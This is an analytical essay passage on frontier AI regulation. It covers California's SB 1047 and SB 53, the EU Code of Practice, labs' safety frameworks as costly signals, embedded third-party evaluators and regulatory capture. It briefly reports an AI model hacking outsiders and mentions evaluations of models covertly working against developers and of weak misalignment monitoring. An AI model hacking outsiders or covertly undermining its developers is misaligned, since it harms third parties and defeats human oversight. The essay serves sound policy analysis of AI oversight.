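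Whether harm meets the threshold also depends on how each bill counts damage. SB 1047 added together the damage from related incidents, but SB 53 counts each incident separately. If a model carried out three linked cyberattacks that each destroyed $400 million of property, the $1.2 billion total would have met SB 1047's threshold. Under SB 53, a court that treated the attacks as separate incidents would find that none met the threshold. SB 53 also excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form.

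In other respects the Californian definition is broad. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the definition lacks two conditions in New York's bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and something the developer could not reasonably have prevented.

The definition has also changed what companies write. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its current scaling policy for dangers such as threats to human existence, and addresses the statutory definition in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53. When Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy in 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to hacking, but the framework covers all three. The law therefore made the company keep addressing risks it had removed from its own policy.

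### SB 1047 as a test of influence

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, five months after Anthropic published its scaling policy. The bill already relied on plans that developers wrote themselves, but the plans had to meet an outside standard. Mowshowitz summarises the requirement as a reasonable written plan for preventing unreasonable risks, which the developer had to publish and follow.

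In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans, without the state enforcing standards before any harm had occurred. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the company's plan when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic also wanted to remove the proposed Division of Frontier Models, a state agency that would oversee the whole process, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

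Legislators accepted much of this in August. They removed the division but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models. The attorney general could seek penalties only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

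Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing.

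Anthropic could therefore change a bill's text within a month, but its lukewarm support was not enough to get the bill signed. The other labs got the veto they wanted. Some of Newsom's reasons resemble their arguments, but people outside the industry made the same arguments, and the veto doesn't show who persuaded him.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much narrower.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as enacted in 2025 |
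|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol, security measures and the ability to shut the model down completely | No separate duty |
| Before release | Assess the model, and do not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
| State body | A board to issue guidance and set auditing standards | The emergency services office receives reports, and the technology department gives advice |
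| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used in training, or 30 per cent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. New York's legislature set the same amounts in its first version of the RAISE Act.

Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The company preferred disclosure, which was the bill's main focus. But SB 53 differed somewhat from Anthropic's 2024 proposal, because it lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework even if nobody gets hurt.

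The influence of the bill's opponents is easier to document. Legislators dropped SB 53's requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for developers from $100 million to $500 million. According to the committee, they made these and other changes to address the concerns of opponents, who were mostly business associations. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the final law does not include such a period.

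Late amendments also weakened the reporting duties. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority such as the police within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of incident count only if the harm has already happened. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is not reportable if nobody is injured. The EU Code requires companies to report a serious security breach of this kind within five days. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

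SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that this excludes most people who work for AI companies. The law also excludes contractors, including those a lab hires to attack its models and find weaknesses.

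### What the California report contributed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

The report gave legislators a reason, independent of the labs' recommendations, to require disclosure. It compared AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers had known that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. Frontier labs know the most about their models' dangers, so the experts wanted them to share that information with policymakers and outside specialists. Anthropic welcomed the same approach, though a lab would be unlikely to compare itself with tobacco companies.

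Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as adopting key elements of the report, including publishing safety practices and reporting incidents. The experts recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 lets the public report incidents too.

Legislators did not follow the experts' report on two important points. The experts had stressed independent evaluation, but the final law does not require audits. They had also warned against using a company's size to decide whom to regulate, because a small developer such as DeepSeek can build a powerful model. The business associations quoted this warning when they argued against SB 53's revenue threshold, but the legislature kept the threshold.

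The report therefore mattered most for the kind of law California passed. It made disclosure requirements more acceptable to a governor who had just rejected stronger regulation. It had less effect on the details, where legislators listened more to the bill's opponents. The report's influence doesn't diminish the labs' contribution, because the report recommended that the state require and extend a practice the labs had already begun.

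### How the EU wrote its code

The EU AI Act required companies to manage systemic risk but left the details to a code of practice. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, could comment on the three drafts released between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025.

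Several of the experts had helped develop the ideas they were now turning into rules. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake chaired the group on how companies govern themselves. One of her deputies was Markus Anderljung, lead author on the paper "Frontier AI Regulation". None of the three worked for a frontier lab, but Bengio and Anderljung had both written papers with people who did.

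In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl complained in a report that large technology companies had enjoyed privileged access. They objected that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups mostly had to submit written comments and, in large online meetings, vote on which questions the chairs should answer. The two groups argued that the companies had used this advantage to weaken the Code. The first draft, for example, required companies to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but by the third draft this had become optional.

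The Commission had announced the separate workshops in advance. It explained that the Code was mainly addressed to developers, who would have to carry it out, and that the other participants would receive a record of the meetings. It left the drafting to the independent experts.

This is a good reason to consult developers about whether a rule is workable. It is a weaker reason to give them more time than anyone else to argue about which risks the Code should cover, because people who might suffer discrimination have at least as much at stake in that decision. The four risks that signatories must assess under the final version (weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation) are close to the ones the labs already tracked. But the companies did not get everything they wanted. The Code included manipulation even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework in April,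 and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went well beyond the AI Act.

The Code in turn affects how companies write their frameworks. METR, which helped Anthropic write the first one, is now helping other companies write theirs to suit the law. It has published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, which companies may copy freely (METR, 2025). The sample draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on what existing company policies have in common.

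### An outside judge in Illinois

The Code also calls for signatories to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. Illinois has gone further, becoming the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

Under SB 53, by contrast, California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework but must first learn about the breach. The evidence may come from the company's own reports, from the few employees the law protects, or from journalists. An auditor who visits every year could find a breach that nobody inside the company had reported.

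How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor has to judge. The clause that California dropped would have had auditors check whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. Such an auditor could report a lab for skipping a test it had promised to run, but would have no grounds to object if the lab had never promised the test. Anthropic's current scaling policy recommends a stronger arrangement for the industry, in which third parties decide whether a developer's argument that its systems are safe is good enough.

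## Whether governments can believe what the documents say

Auditors can report that a lab broke its framework only after it has done so, but an official has to decide how far to trust the document when it arrives. The company that wrote it benefits from looking careful whether or not it is. Economists call this a signalling problem. An official can use a statement to tell careful companies from careless ones only if a careless company would lose more than it gained by making the same statement.

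### A toy example

Suppose a government deals with one careful lab and one careless lab and can't tell which is which. Being believed is worth 10 to either lab, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Action | Careful lab's gain if officials believe it | Careless lab's gain if officials believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety document | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Make a binding commitment to delay risky models | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

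Each lab loses only 1 by publishing, so both publish and officials learn nothing from a document's existence. Neither lab stops, because the one that did would look worse than its rival. The careful lab loses only 4 by committing to hold back risky models, because it would have held back most of them anyway. The careless lab would lose 12 in business, so only the careful lab makes the commitment.

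This works only while being believed is worth more than 4 and less than 12. If a large government contract raised the prize to 15, the careless lab would come out 3 ahead by committing too. A way out of the promise has a similar effect. If the careless lab has a chance *p* of dropping the commitment before it costs anything, then:

expected cost = 12 × (1 − p)

That falls below 10 once *p* exceeds one in six, and *p* is probably higher than that for a lab that can rewrite its own framework next year.

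### Four ways to pay

CSET applied this reasoning to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. They sorted costly signals by how the sender pays:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- *Sunk costs* fall at the start, as when a company builds expensive testing facilities.
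- *Installment costs* come later and keep coming, as with continuing verification.
- *Reducible costs* also come up front, but the sender may earn them back. Research into more interpretable models could eventually lead to a better product.

Most of a safety framework ties hands, so its cost depends on somebody noticing a breach and caring about it.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought OpenAI's detailed published account of GPT-4's risks had done little to convince a wider audience, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had set off a rush among competitors. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. They counted the delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up attention and customers while it waited.

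Toner was then on the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, according to 80,000 Hours. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had reprimanded her for the paper, which he considered dangerous to OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work. Altman wrote to colleagues that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Signalling theory supports him, because a director has more to lose than an outsider by criticising the company. The quarrel was one of several before the board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

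Some people took Anthropic's delay to mean that the company would never release a model more capable than its rivals', but in March 2024 it launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than theirs. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) distinguishes how hard a signal is to fake from how its meaning changes with context and time. Holding back a finished product is hard to fake, but it doesn't show what the company will do with the next one.

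### The record on the White House and Seoul pledges

Officials can also check whether labs have kept earlier promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own material, published by the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator; leaks and press reports did not count.

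OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

A score of zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason to keep details of their defences from thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. High scores are ambiguous too, because companies earn them by publishing, which is the easy action in the toy example. The study therefore measures openness better than care. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that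 companies report what they changed as a result.

The Seoul pledge of 2024 was more specific, but several signatories never published the framework they had promised. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the frameworks that twelve companies did publish, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores, published in late 2025, ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. They measure the quality of the promises, so a company could keep every promise and still score badly.

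Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British legislators accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul pledge on transparency. Google replied that it was honouring the pledge. Both sides could maintain their position because the pledge set no deadline for such reports and nobody had the authority to rule on the matter.

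### When Anthropic changed its promises

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which was among the most demanding commitments any lab had made. Chief science officer Jared Kaplan told TIME, in remarks quoted by The Next Web, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

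Kaplan's reason may be sincere. A pause puts a lab further behind when its rivals are moving faster, and a careful lab might well decide that it could no longer accept one. But officials who had treated the promise as evidence of care now know that Anthropic could drop it when keeping it became a greater disadvantage. In the toy example, they should raise their estimate of *p* for every lab whose promises depend on its competitors.

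Nathan Calvin of Encode included this change to the scaling policy in a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the list with Amodei's reply. Another item concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but he defended the policy change as necessary flexibility.

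Amodei answered with a list of safety measures that had cost Anthropic business. They include strict filters against biological misuse, the restricted release of Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon. That clash began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and ended with the supply chain designation. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

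These costly signals are evidence only of what a company will make sacrifices for. A company that gives up a military contract over surveillance has shown that it cares about surveillance, but not that its estimate of how often its models deceive people is right. Good intentions may not help much with that estimate. A security blogger's review of the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which is evidence of its honesty, but anyone who had relied on its earlier account of those safeguards was misinformed.

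### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Such mistakes are a reason to have someone outside the company check its documents. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR staff reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

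Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples the company left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

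An official who read only that METR agreed would miss most of this. Reassurance that depends on a model's limited capabilities no longer holds when the next model is stronger, and METR had already relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The conclusion would have been more likely to hold for a stronger model if safeguards had been the main reason for it.

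Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. This is decent evidence that the company tolerates criticism, although nobody outside would have known if it had vetoed the review.

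### Assessors inside the labs

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see that material and share their reasoned conclusions instead.

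A month later OpenAI followed with four pilots, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its own pilot, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms of the other three.

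| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and from automated research | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | As above; it can use what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
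| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its six-week pilot does not provide that. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce may publish the refusals. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects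 to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily, but considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definite finding, and officials should not read an inconclusive result as evidence of safety.

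Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The assessment still gave the public information that Anthropic's report had not. In August the company had told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate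 but was much more confident than the analysis behind it. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What checking does to the cost of a false statement

A company tempted to exaggerate has to weigh what it would gain against the chance of exposure:

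a false statement pays if gain > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a lab gains 10 by lying and loses 40 if it is caught. If only employees could expose the lie and the chance was 5 per cent, the expected loss would be 2, so the lab would still benefit from lying. Evaluators who read internal records might raise the chance to 50 per cent and the expected loss to 20, which is more than the gain. A truthful lab pays for the evaluators' desks and computers and gives up some secrecy, but it doesn't face that expected loss. Outside checking can therefore turn the same statement from cheap talk into a costly signal.

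Approved lists of employees and narrow access reduce the chance that an assessor discovers anything. Redactions reduce the company's loss if one does, because an assessor who says "we disagree, but can't show you why" does less damage than one who quotes the document. The right to say that redactions mattered restores some of that loss. Law can increase it, as California does by fining companies for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, which should make misleading statements more expensive, since investors can sue over them.

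None of this helps if a claim is too vague to be proved false. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, points out that companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). If a lab has promised to use its "holistic judgment", an evaluator with complete access can report what the lab did but will struggle to show that it broke its promise.

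The evaluator also has to be willing to deliver bad news. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to leave it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticism of Anthropic in October suggests that it has not become too lenient, but the objection about its authority still holds because Anthropic can end the arrangement. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms do not mention any government, so officials may have to rely on the redacted version like everyone else.

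### Which revisions are bad news

Labs reply, with good reason, that a document has to change when knowledge does. Anthropic's best tests for automated research no longer distinguish between its models, which have become too good at them, and it would be silly to keep such a test in a framework just for consistency. Outside review can also prompt improvements. After reviewing a section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected the company to revise the public version and wrote an updated review to cover the changes (METR (2026)). A lab that could never revise its text would probably write something vaguer to begin with.

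What should worry an official most is a rule that a lab loosens just as the rule is about to cost it something. Suppose a careful lab does this in one case out of five, because it has learned something new, and a careless lab does it in four out of five. An official who started with even odds should then put the chance that the lab is careful at:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20 per cent

If both kinds of lab loosen distant rules equally often, the same edit two years earlier would tell the official nothing.

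By this standard, OpenAI's August 2026 plan to rewrite its framework was badly timed, though the company did not use it to avoid rating a model Critical soon afterwards. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research between its February and August risk reports, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). METR thinks the company's models may have crossed the early-warning line during that period. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold for convenience, but it justifies asking how the same models would have fared under the old one.

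The reason a company gives for a change also matters. If it cites new evidence about a danger, outside evaluators can examine that evidence and say whether it supports the change. Competition is a weaker reason, because every lab can cite it at once and it doesn't show whether the danger has shrunk. Replacing a measurable test with the company's own judgment is also a problem, even if the company intends to be just as strict, because outsiders can no longer check whether it is.

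Officials could partly solve the problem by asking any lab that changes its safety document to report on its current models under both the old and new wording for at least a year. A lab with a good reason for the change would lose little by doing this.

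## Whether labs' influence amounts to regulatory capture

A lab can write honest safety documents and still get a law that serves the company better than it serves the public. Critics call this regulatory capture. It is easy to show that labs have influenced legislation, since California's legislators said so in SB 53, but harder to show that this influence has left the public worse off.

### What counts as capture

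The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971, concluding that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Engstrom (2013) explains that the theory rests on unequal stakes. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to each of five companies and costs 250 million people $4 each. The public loses $1 billion and the companies gain only $500 million. But each company has a good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would take the time to oppose the rule over $4.

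Stigler's theory is usually explained as established firms using strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. Most writers on AI capture still have this version in mind, according to Wei and colleagues, but scholars after Stigler also count rules that are too weak as capture.

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) worried about officials who receive too much information. US administrative law does not limit what participants send to an agency, and it gives them reasons to send more than anyone needs. Wagner argues that this makes the agency's decisions obscure to everyone except well-informed insiders. In AI, the usual complaint is that companies share too little. Information overload came up in only one of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, while companies withholding information or choosing what to release came up in far more.

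Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does, without receiving any favours or documents. Engstrom describes this as a "creeping colonization of ideas". James Kwak applied the idea to the financial crisis in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Regulators may go easy on people who share their background, move in the same circles or have higher status.

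Status came up in seven of the interviews on AI. One expert thought politicians echo executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes in finance. But the interviews took place in early 2024, when the British institute had only recently begun hiring from the labs, so the question is worth asking again.

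All these theories are hard to prove. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, points out that much of the evidence from several generations of research is correlational. If a government bans an additive that the largest food company has already stopped using, the ban suits that company, but officials may have acted purely on the medical evidence. A rule that matches an industry's wishes therefore doesn't prove capture. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, gives their definition of "strong" capture, which requires an industry to intend to turn regulation away from the public interest, act on that intention, and succeed consistently or repeatedly.

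Few cases meet that standard. The book's conclusion describes past claims of capture as often greatly exaggerated, because agencies have defences such as judicial review, press scrutiny and public comment periods. These defences protect frontier AI policy less well, because much of the labs' contact with government has been at summits, in voluntary testing agreements and in legislators' offices, where no law requires a comment period and there is often no decision for a court to review.

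Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as regulatory capture when it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. A bad law written without any help from companies therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does a good law that a company persuaded officials to adopt. The test depends on what one thinks the public interest is, and the experts interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts agreed much less on other goals.

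### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues asked the experts which channels of influence mattered most in US policy on general-purpose AI.

| Channel | Interviews naming it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often privately or at social events |
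| Academic capture | 10 | Companies shape research through money, jobs and access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information or release what suits them |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical expertise or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor coverage and events, or build ties with journalists |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US policy, but they feared it might, and most expected capture to lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry hardly mattered in an industry where a training run could cost a billion dollars.

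Wei and colleagues' examples of agenda-setting relate closely to safety frameworks. One expert said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. A policy expert in Britain added that a technical debate excludes groups with a stake in the political question. Wei and colleagues note, however, that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

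Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, so others might have answered differently. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for evidence in the news instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from bribery to the sponsorship of conferences, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. They had collected 25 of these articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the first three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU AI Act.

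Birhane and colleagues also recorded how companies and politicians justified their actions. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

The total of 249 is less reliable than it looks. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers had collected and in 3 per cent of the Reuters reports.

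Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Some of their mechanisms would also fail Wei and colleagues' test. A company that ignores copyright law has broken a rule without changing it, and a minister who repeats an industry argument may simply agree with it. They nonetheless end by calling on policymakers to treat corporate influence as an emergency, which their count alone can't justify. The count is better evidence of which arguments are in circulation, the most common being those for less regulation.

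### Burdening rivals or keeping rules weak

People who accuse labs of capture often fail to distinguish between two complaints that would lead to very different laws. One is that labs exaggerate the dangers of AI to get strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The other is that labs talk about safety to persuade governments that strict rules are unnecessary.

Metcalf makes the first complaint in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), which defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper lists three features that make AI safety especially vulnerable: the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold most of the power. Those firms could use safety rules to entrench themselves and create unfair barriers to competition, at the expense of smaller developers and the public.

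The same summary cites surveys in which between 62 and 79 per cent of people support regulating AI, and reports Metcalf's view that how the rules are written matters as much as their purpose. Popular support could make the problem worse, since few politicians want to vote against something called a safety bill. Metcalf also reviews and criticises a few proposals for preventing capture. The fact that no AI law has yet produced a monopoly doesn't refute the paper, which is a warning about what could happen.

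The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, uses Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how regulatory capture could happen even if safety advocates are sincere. Baptists support legal restrictions on alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers support them because they profit from selling it illegally. R Street compares safety advocates to the Baptists and large AI companies to the bootleggers. Vice President JD Vance raised a similar suspicion at the Paris summit in February 2025, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit (quoted in Harrison, 2025, *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*).

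OpenAI's position in 2023 best fits the complaint of regulatory capture. Altman asked the Senate to require licences for the most powerful systems, and licensing is a standard way to keep competitors out. But Congress did not create a licensing requirement, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year.

The laws that passed give large labs little advantage over small rivals. Suppose it costs $5 million a year to write, update and follow a safety framework. That would be half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but only 0.025 per cent for a lab earning $20 billion, so a rule that applied to every developer would strongly favour the lab. California requires a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the same cost would be less than 1 per cent of revenue.

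Yew and Judge make the second complaint in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They build on a 2003 paper by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed how companies can use technology to reduce the law's burden on them. Wu's main example was file-sharing software, whose makers designed it to get around copyright law. He called this a mechanism of avoidance and contrasted it with mechanisms of change, such as lobbying, which influence the law itself.

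Yew and Judge find that companies avoid regulation through techniques they promote as protecting privacy or reducing bias. One example is synthetic data, which is text or images that a computer generates for training other models. Because it describes no real person and may have no human author, a company can argue that neither privacy law nor copyright law applies to it.

Their more original claim is that safety techniques can act as mechanisms of change. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land on purpose so that an approaching fire has nothing left to consume. For dangerous capability evaluations, the argument goes like this:

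1. Labs present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards.
2. Labs also describe the science of testing as too young for strict laws. In 2024 Amodei called its immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
3. Governments therefore put their effort into improving the science, and work with labs and outside researchers, some of whom have industry funding.
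4. This work makes the tests more respectable, and voluntary frameworks based on them start to look like enough.

Yew and Judge make similar arguments about two other practices. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the AI Act exempts much of it. Some companies also train models with feedback from other models, which Yew and Judge think draws attention away from the people whose labour AI depends on and makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

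They do not argue that any of these techniques fail to make AI safer, and they do not need to show that a company is insincere, because a useful test can still weaken the case for a law. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* likewise describes most work labeled as safety as voluntary and industry-led, and argues that concern about extreme risks brought governments closer to technology companies.

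The argument is weakest where it claims that steps 1 and 2 conflict. A test can be good enough to make a cautious company pause and investigate but still too crude for a court to use. For example, Anthropic's biology tests could no longer rule out danger, but they did not prove it either. The argument that testing is too immature for a strict law becomes suspicious when it has no end date. A lab that makes this argument should be able to describe the evidence that would change its mind.

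Events since the paper came out in September 2025 partly support Yew and Judge's argument. Voluntary frameworks did not stop California, New York and Illinois from passing laws, but those laws let companies set the thresholds, which is close to the self-governance they describe.

A single law could also do both. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. To detect this, an official would have to compare what each company did before the law with what it had to change afterwards.

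### What defenders answer

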